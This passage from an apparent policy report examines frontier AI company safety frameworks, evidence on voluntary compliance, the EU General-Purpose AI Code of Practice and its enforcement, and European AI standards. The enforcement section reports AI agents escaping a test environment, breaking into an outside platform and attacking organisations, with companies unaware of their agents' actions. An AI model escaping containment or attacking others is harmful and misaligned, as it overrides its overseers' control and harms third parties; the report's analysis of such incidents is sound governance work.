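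At several companies, the consequences of reaching a threshold depend partly on what competitors do. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if competitors had nothing equivalent, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. DeepMind's version 3.0 allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk to what competitors already offer. So if one company releases a model that helps people build weapons, a second can argue that its own equally capable model changes little, and a third can point to both. Stelling and colleagues report concerns that this could weaken standards across the industry. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's answer that a company with static thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

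One paper scored all twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and DeepMind 20, and the median was 18. A framework combining the best provision adopted on each criterion would have scored only 54. The low totals partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard. It is more worrying that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because without a stated limit outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

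The scores have limits. The researchers graded documents, so a company that is careful in practice but publishes little scores poorly. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks than on what the frameworks say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audits exist.

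Some companies' records on voluntary commitments are discouraging. Four major developers agreed at Britain's first AI summit in November 2023 to open their models for testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. It released the model without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests and limits, despite having committed to share evaluation results. In August it published a final framework without the thresholds.

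Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure compliance, using the White House commitments of 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They looked for evidence in what had been published by the end of 2024 by each of the 16 signatories, the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest.

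OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average was 53. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives the average there as 17 per cent in one place and 23 in another, because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the table. At least ten companies scored zero. All 16 published something about what their models could do, which they already had strong commercial reasons to do.

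A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose their defences against theft. Some high scores are misleading too. The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either and mostly got full marks by default. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent.

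The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical guidance and gives its members a way to share information. But the Forum also selects companies with a safety record, and its members are large and publish a lot. The study also did not establish what the companies would have done if they had never signed. It supports the narrower conclusion that many companies had published little evidence of keeping these promises a year or more after making them.

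### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It specified capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

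Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. It said the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, as Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It had also hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this had not happened. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review.

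The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regarded this as a broken promise, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Critics asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. A member of Anthropic's staff, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

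The reply is a fair reading of the old policy. But it also means that outsiders could never have relied on the pledge when it mattered most, with Anthropic holding a model it could not yet make safe and competitors pressing ahead. Anthropic did at least explain itself at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and DeepMind.

Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Whether its new policy still honours the original promise depends on where it sets its thresholds, and nobody is responsible for judging whether it does. Anthropic's version history lists three more versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, so four took effect in about three months.

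### What a shared legal definition would add

CSIS compared nine state bills, international texts and voluntary proposals, and found broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The texts differ on which models and companies this applies to, and a shared legal definition would help reduce those differences.

A common definition would make companies easier to compare. The White House commitments changed scope between signings, so Wang and colleagues had to choose a flagship model for each company themselves. They also had to score companies on protecting model weights even when those companies did little model development of their own. A common definition would let researchers ask the same questions about the same class of models and leave out companies to which the questions did not apply.

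Coverage would also no longer depend on which companies chose to sign. A law can cover DeepSeek or Mistral if they offer their models where it applies. But a definition on its own would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge, because the company changed what it promised to do, not which models the promise covered. Only a binding duty could have done that, and if it also bound Anthropic's competitors, it would address the company's objection to pausing alone. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments when they came out but said regulation would have to accompany them. The EU's Code of Practice has since turned similar frameworks into a text with legal effect.

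One drawback of a legal definition is that it updates more slowly. The Seoul definition automatically stops covering GPT-5 when better models arrive, but under a law an official has to change the numerical threshold or, if the law copies Seoul's relative wording, decide which models are the most advanced.

Fixing the capability thresholds as well would have a larger drawback. Companies could no longer loosen them quietly, as DeepMind may have done, but they would also find it harder to correct a threshold that testing had shown to be set at the wrong level. The alternative is to let companies keep writing their own thresholds and punish them for breaking their own frameworks, as California does. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will".

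## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary text with legal effects

Under the Seoul commitments, companies decided for themselves which of their models counted as frontier models, and no authority checked their safety frameworks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commits developers of the most advanced models to write a framework, but the AI Act determines which models it covers. Signing is optional, but the AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the Code.

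### How the Code was written

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and it set a deadline of 2 May 2025. According to the European Commission, it could have adopted common rules for every provider if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. This gave companies a reason to help draft a voluntary code, since they could not opt out of common rules.

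Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, along with representatives of the member states and outside observers. Model developers also attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the process. Drafting began in October 2024, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

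Among the participants, organisations of authors, musicians and publishers pressed for stricter copyright rules. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly met their objection. It requires developers to look for such risks, but these are not among the four risks that developers must assess for every model in the systemic-risk category.

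The final version of the Code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It contains 40 measures, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). By 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had assessed the Code as adequate, so companies could rely on it when their duties began the next day.

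### Which developers the safety chapter covers

Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, of which there are 5 to 15 worldwide according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Code relies on the Act's category of models with systemic risk, so it does not need its own definition of a frontier model. That category includes the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and the Commission's power to designate models below it.

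This makes the scope much clearer than under the Seoul commitments, and a company can't reduce it by taking a narrow view of what counts as "most advanced". But any mistake in the legal threshold also affects the Code's scope. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the safety chapter would probably stop applying to a signatory's model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the Code's text stayed the same.

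### One developer's steps through the safety chapter

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans a model well above the threshold and notifies the Commission on 1 March. Under the Code, it must have a safety framework in place within four weeks, by 29 March, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. In the framework, the company describes how it will assess risks, which results would lead it to add safeguards, and when it will test the model again during development.

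The company also has to specify who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee risk management while the head of research owns the risks from a new model. A risk officer would support and monitor that work, and an internal auditor would check it. The person who decides that a model is safe should not also check that decision.

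Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that the model could create. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital network.

The company then tests the model. The evaluators need enough time and computing power, and suitable tools, to bring out the model's full capabilities. Independent external evaluators must normally test it as well. The company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search. The second exception may matter for some time, since the European Commission acknowledges that external evaluation is still developing and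 that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

The company compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, mainly in terms of capabilities. For instance, a high tier might cover models that can reliably find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company might accept that risk only with certain safeguards. It must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

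The Code commits signatories not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. Anthropic removed a similar pledge from its own policy in February 2026 but, as a signatory, remained committed under the Code. It still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the AI Office. Signatories must also record how and why they have changed their frameworks, which Google DeepMind did not do publicly when it rewrote its thresholds in 2025.

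The company must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version first. The public gets at most a summary, so outside researchers could not score these reports as they scored the companies' published frameworks.

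After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| death of a person | 10 days |
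| serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. If a model attacks another organisation on 1 July and the developer finds out on 20 July, the first report is due on 25 July. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report, although the poor monitoring may itself break the Code.

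### What signing changes in law

Every provider has the same duties under the AI Act, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how the provider demonstrates that it meets them. A signatory can point to the Code, and the European Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether the signatory follows it. A company that hasn't signed has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the Code. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

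The Commission may treat commitments that a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. For one with a turnover of 200 million, 3 per cent would be 6 million, so the maximum is 15 million. The Commission has not published a fixed discount for signatories and does not have to give one.

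Adherence to the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. If the AI Office thinks a signatory tested its model too superficially, the company can cite its adherence as evidence, but it still has to demonstrate that it complied with the law. If the company had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to show that it had not complied. In practice the difference may be modest, because the Commission has already declared the Code adequate and would find it awkward to argue that a company that followed it closely broke the law. The difference matters more where the Code is vague and the two sides disagree about what it requires.

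Fines apply to breaches of the Act, so a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines does not automatically owe a fine. However, it loses its easiest way of showing that it complied with the Act. The Code also gives companies no safe harbour against lawsuits by injured people.

### Who signed and who refused

The Code had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing was a bigger step for Mistral than for some of the others, because it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The Code commits Mistral to give the AI Office such a framework once it has a model in the systemic-risk category.

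The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 by September. Eight had dropped off the list and one had joined, while the large developers all remained. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The eight were all little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, so they may not have developed general-purpose models themselves.

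xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its duties in those two areas, but it gets the benefits of signing for the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It is hard to assess whether the Code as a whole goes far beyond the Act, because the Act states many duties so generally that almost any detailed measure adds something. Refusing had limited consequences at first, because providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1.

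Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code is therefore weakest as a common standard for Chinese developers and Meta, although the Act still applies to any models they offer in the EU.

### The Signatory Taskforce and the Commission's interpretation of the Code

Companies that sign still have to agree with the AI Office on what the measures require in practice. They do this partly through the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how evidence from a model's real-world use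 could supplement pre-release tests. The participants also discussed how openly developers should describe the software that collects training material from websites.

Companies outside the Taskforce take no part in these discussions, but the AI Office may later compare their measures with the Code as the Taskforce has come to understand it.

The Commission's October 2026 report on the four risk roles goes further by interpreting the Code as lawyers interpret EU legislation. It examines the Code's wording, context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also gives companies a checklist. Companies that signed the Code in 2025 can therefore face a detailed official interpretation of their voluntary commitments that did not exist when they signed.

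### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A 60-member scientific panel supports its work (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

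The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. The companies it asked about copyright and training data had not taken part in its informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some of the companies the office contacted were Chinese. This fits the Commission's warning that it would ask more of companies it knew less about. But the leading developers that had signed the code also received formal questions.

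Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, soon became the main test of the new powers. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

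The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said they had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. That is a serious problem for any system whose reporting deadline depends on when the company discovers an incident. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

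Whether the Act applied to these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

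This answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which the systemic-risk duties apply as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, even in the middle of training. The lawyers can point, though, to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Code helps the Commission somewhat, since both companies promised to assess risks while developing their models. But if a court decided that the Act did not yet apply, breaking that promise would not be enough for a fine. A precise compute threshold doesn't help here, because the dispute is about when in a model's life the duties begin, not whether the model is large.

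In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Whether companies can really refuse

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The law firm Paul Weiss titled part of its advice "The Code is King" and called the Code the only safe harbour available, using "safe harbour" loosely to mean protection in dealings with the regulator.

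Even a very large developer can decline to sign, as Meta did, and xAI was able to sign only one chapter. The two companies reportedly facing formal proceedings both signed the full code. So far there is little sign that the Commission punishes companies for not signing, though it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

A company that hasn't signed the Code may still have to explain, measure by measure, how its own approach differs. Officials have also begun to describe parts of the Code as if they were law. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code. If the AI Office held Meta to that requirement, Meta could argue that good internal testing was an adequate alternative,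 and the Court of Justice might eventually have to decide.

The objection is therefore wrong about signing but partly right about the Code's content. The objection would be stronger if the Commission used its power to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code "general validity within the Union". The guidelines do not explain what approval would mean for a company that had refused to sign.

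### Whether industry wrote its own rules

Conversely, some critics worry that the companies had too much influence over the text. They can point to Virkkunen's statement in July 2025, reported by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs". The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them access that most other participants lacked.

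But independent experts wrote the final wording, and it includes terms the companies had not agreed to in Seoul, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and unredacted access for the AI Office. Meta also refused the text, which it would have had less reason to do if the text simply reflected its wishes. Meta's refusal is only weak evidence about the other developers, because a Code that suited rivals such as OpenAI or Google might well be unattractive to Meta.

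The companies have the most control over how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory still defines its own risk tiers, chooses most of its tests and writes the report that justifies releasing the model. Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell make a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they say that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

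The drafters left the risk criteria to each company rather than fixing common capability thresholds. This was defensible in 2025 because, without reliable, agreed tests, common thresholds could have been wrong for every signatory at once. It becomes less so as the AI Office collects reports from several developers and can compare them. If one company accepts a risk that two others consider unacceptable, the AI Office will be able to demand an explanation.

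## How standards bodies write AI standards for the law

The European Commission regards the Code of Practice as a stopgap until harmonised standards exist. There are none yet for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, is for high-risk AI systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, so even a small model can be part of one. But a standard for frontier models would have to go through the same stages, so the history of EN 18286 gives an idea of how long they take.

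### From the request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. For AI, CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for writing those standards. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them a formal request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act entered into force more than a year later. The request asked for finished standards by 30 April 2025, and the Commission replaced it with a revised version in 2025.

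A working group of JTC 21 drafted EN 18286, which describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The law firm CMS says that "quality" here means complying with the Act and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas older quality standards aim at customer satisfaction. The draft applied to providers of any size.

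Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards or vote on them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

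In the next stage, the public enquiry, national standards bodies circulate the draft, collect comments and vote. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, the twelve weeks that the national bodies had. Seventeen partner organisations could also comment. The national bodies then held a formal vote on the final text. The planned dates below for the enquiry, vote and publication come from catalogue entries in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and, for the vote, a later iTeh Standards page.

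| Stage of EN 18286 | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry begins | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote ends | 2 December 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | 31 January 2027 | July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | later in 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

The committee finished about six months ahead of its later schedule but more than a year after the original deadline. The citation came ten weeks after 2 August 2026, when many of the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

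Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting the law. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

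Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider following EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the standard, an authority that thinks its procedures are inadequate has to prove it. But the presumption does not extend to Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so even if the company's procedures were excellent, EN 18286 would not protect it from a complaint that its software ranks applicants badly.

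### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the high-risk duties could legally have begun in August 2026 without them. But each company would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate", and might have learned years later that the authorities disagreed. This would have been hardest for small companies, which can least afford legal advice.

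In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the duties until standards or other support became available. Once the Commission confirmed this, companies would have had six months to prepare for uses such as recruitment and twelve months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would have started by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, even if the standards were still missing.

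The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards but kept those two dates. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance became more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and because of delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that check products. Late standards were therefore only part of the reason for the postponement, and some countries would have had no authority ready to supervise compliance even if the standards had been on time.

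Fixed start dates seem the better choice. If a law starts only when a standard is ready, the people drafting the standard influence when the law begins, and some of them work for companies that the law will bind. Even without bad faith, ordinary committee disagreements could delay the law. A fixed date also lets companies plan, although lawmakers who have postponed a duty once can postpone it again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

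The Commission could also write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

The duties for general-purpose models needed no such delay, because the Code of Practice took only about nine months to draft and was ready before the duties began.

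### No known request for a frontier standard

Article 40 of the AI Act also provides for harmonised standards on the duties of general-purpose model providers. However, the Commission's two known AI standardisation requests both concern high-risk systems. Its February 2026 account to the Ombudsman mentions no other requests, and none for models with systemic risk seems to have become public by December. JTC 21 could start preliminary work without a request, but there is no clear sign that it has.

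EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the first request to citation. If the Commission requested a frontier standard in January 2027 and the work took as long, the citation would come in the middle of 2030. By then the models and testing methods the committee started with would be badly out of date. The committee could save time by starting from the Code's measures, which developers are already applying.

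The Commission's checklist would cause another difficulty, because under it requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Much of the Code's safety chapter concerns the company, including who is responsible for a risk and whether evaluators have enough time and computing power. EN 18286 also regulates how a company works, but the Commission cited it anyway, presumably because Article 17 requires a management system. The same reasoning could justify such requirements in a frontier standard wherever the Act places a duty on the provider, but the standard would still need to turn judgements about dangerous capabilities into reproducible tests.

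### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

An international standard for managing AI already existed when JTC 21 was drafting EN 18286. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An independent certifier can then inspect this management system and issue a certificate, which customers can ask for in a contract.

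The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act because it found "foundational differences" in how the two define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO's management standards define risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a recruitment tool occasionally rejects good candidates because of their accents, a company might reasonably rank this low among its business risks, but the Act would treat it as a harm to the candidates. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider such effects, but it leaves them more freedom than the Act does to decide what to do about them.

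Any organisation that develops or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer, can adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The standard has no separate category for frontier models and no compute threshold. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate is evidence of how the company manages its work, but a certifier does not have to test whether Claude could help someone build a weapon.

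NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is less formal. Congress asked for it, and NIST wrote it through public workshops and drafts that anyone could comment on. It groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank might make someone responsible for its lending model, list who could be harmed by it, measure its error rates for different groups and then decide whether to keep using it. The framework is free to read, and organisations choose the parts that suit them. NIST offers no certificate and sets no pass mark, so a company's statement that it "follows the framework" can mean very little.

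The framework does not single out frontier models either. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons. The profile refers to the "dual-use foundation models" of Biden's executive order but does not limit its advice to them. NIST also drafted separate guidance on the misuse of those models, which uses the order's term. Its office CAISI now tests the capabilities of the most advanced models.

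A developer therefore could not use any of the three documents to determine whether its model is a frontier model. Some American states require large developers to disclose which standards they use, and the documents can still be useful under such laws, but someone has to add the tests that only very capable models need.

### Who has the time and money to take part

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that companies were the main users of the standards and had expertise the committee needed. It also cited a 2025 JTC 21 survey, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

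The survey only partly answers the complaint, because it counts people rather than the hours they spend on drafting, and a self-described independent consultant may still have clients in the industry. Outsiders cannot easily check for such ties, because the committee's member list omits professional affiliations and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other.

Some smaller interests have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

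The EU provides modest funding for this. On average, it gives ANEC 1.37 million euros a year and the trade unions 366,000 euros, for work on all standards, not just those for AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part remain among the main obstacles for such organisations.

The committee for a frontier standard would probably be harder to balance. Few companies have models with systemic risk, and their staff have much of the knowledge about how to test them. The committee might write tests that do not work if it excluded these staff, but if they dominated it, they would be helping to set the rules for supervising their own companies. Academic and government evaluators could make the committee less dependent on company staff if someone paid for their time.

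### Access to texts with legal effect

In a 2016 case about crushed stone in an Irish building, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Yet standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and usually sell them. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sold even the draft of EN 18286, with prices starting at 149.80 euros. That price is trivial for OpenAI, but the cost would add up for a charity or a journalist who wanted to check a whole set of standards.

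Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to know the law. The judgment gives the public a way to obtain such standards from the Commission, though it doesn't require standards bodies to stop selling them.

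The Commission reads the judgment as applying to a standard only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. On that reading, EN 18286 became part of EU law on 14 October 2026, but the drafts, minutes and agendas never did. The Commission adds that releasing preparatory documents would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it must therefore refuse to release them unless another overriding public interest applies.

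In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public could see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Even if the Commission's position is right in law, it is weak in practice, because people can insist on a free copy only when the text is finished and they can no longer easily change it. The public enquiry helps, since anyone may comment, and the Greek standards body put CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website. But commenters still cannot see which companies argued for which wording.

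The Commission has also described its role in two rather different ways. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce or for their process. A year later it told the Ombudsman that it was responsible for monitoring the process in detail and checking the results, and that critics had quoted the earlier letter incompletely. Both statements leave the technical wording to the standards bodies. But Commission officials attend the meetings and can stop the resulting standards from having legal effect, which gives them considerable influence that they could use to ask for more openness. Anjinho asked them to do so on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

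### Future editions

The Commission's decision cites a particular edition of the standard, EN 18286:2026. If CEN and CENELEC publish a better edition in 2028, companies that follow it will get no presumption of conformity from it until the Commission cites it too. This keeps a public authority in charge of what has legal effect, but causes some delay.

By contrast, Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, tied one of its legal defences to the "latest version" of NIST's framework. NIST, a federal agency, could therefore change the conditions of that defence without any vote in Colorado. Giving this power to a private standards body is more objectionable, because voters cannot remove its members even indirectly. Some American state courts have refused to let legislatures adopt a private body's future revisions in advance.

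A statute could also take a middle course and let a new edition take effect after, say, 60 days unless the regulator objected. The regulator would keep its veto but would not have to repeat the whole approval procedure for every corrected benchmark. It would still need enough staff to read each new edition in time, because otherwise editions would take effect without review.

### What a drafting committee needs from the law

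JTC 21 could write EN 18286 without deciding which AI systems are high-risk, because the Act had already defined them. A committee writing a standard for frontier models would need the law to specify which models count, which harms matter and when the duties begin. When the duties begin is already disputed in Europe for models that escape during testing. If the law were vague on these points, the committee could not clarify it, because under the Commission's checklist it must not interpret the law.

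It could do a great deal about measurement. Suppose a developer trains a model for 5 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors but has only a rough idea of how fully it used them. At 50 per cent of their peak speed, the training compute is

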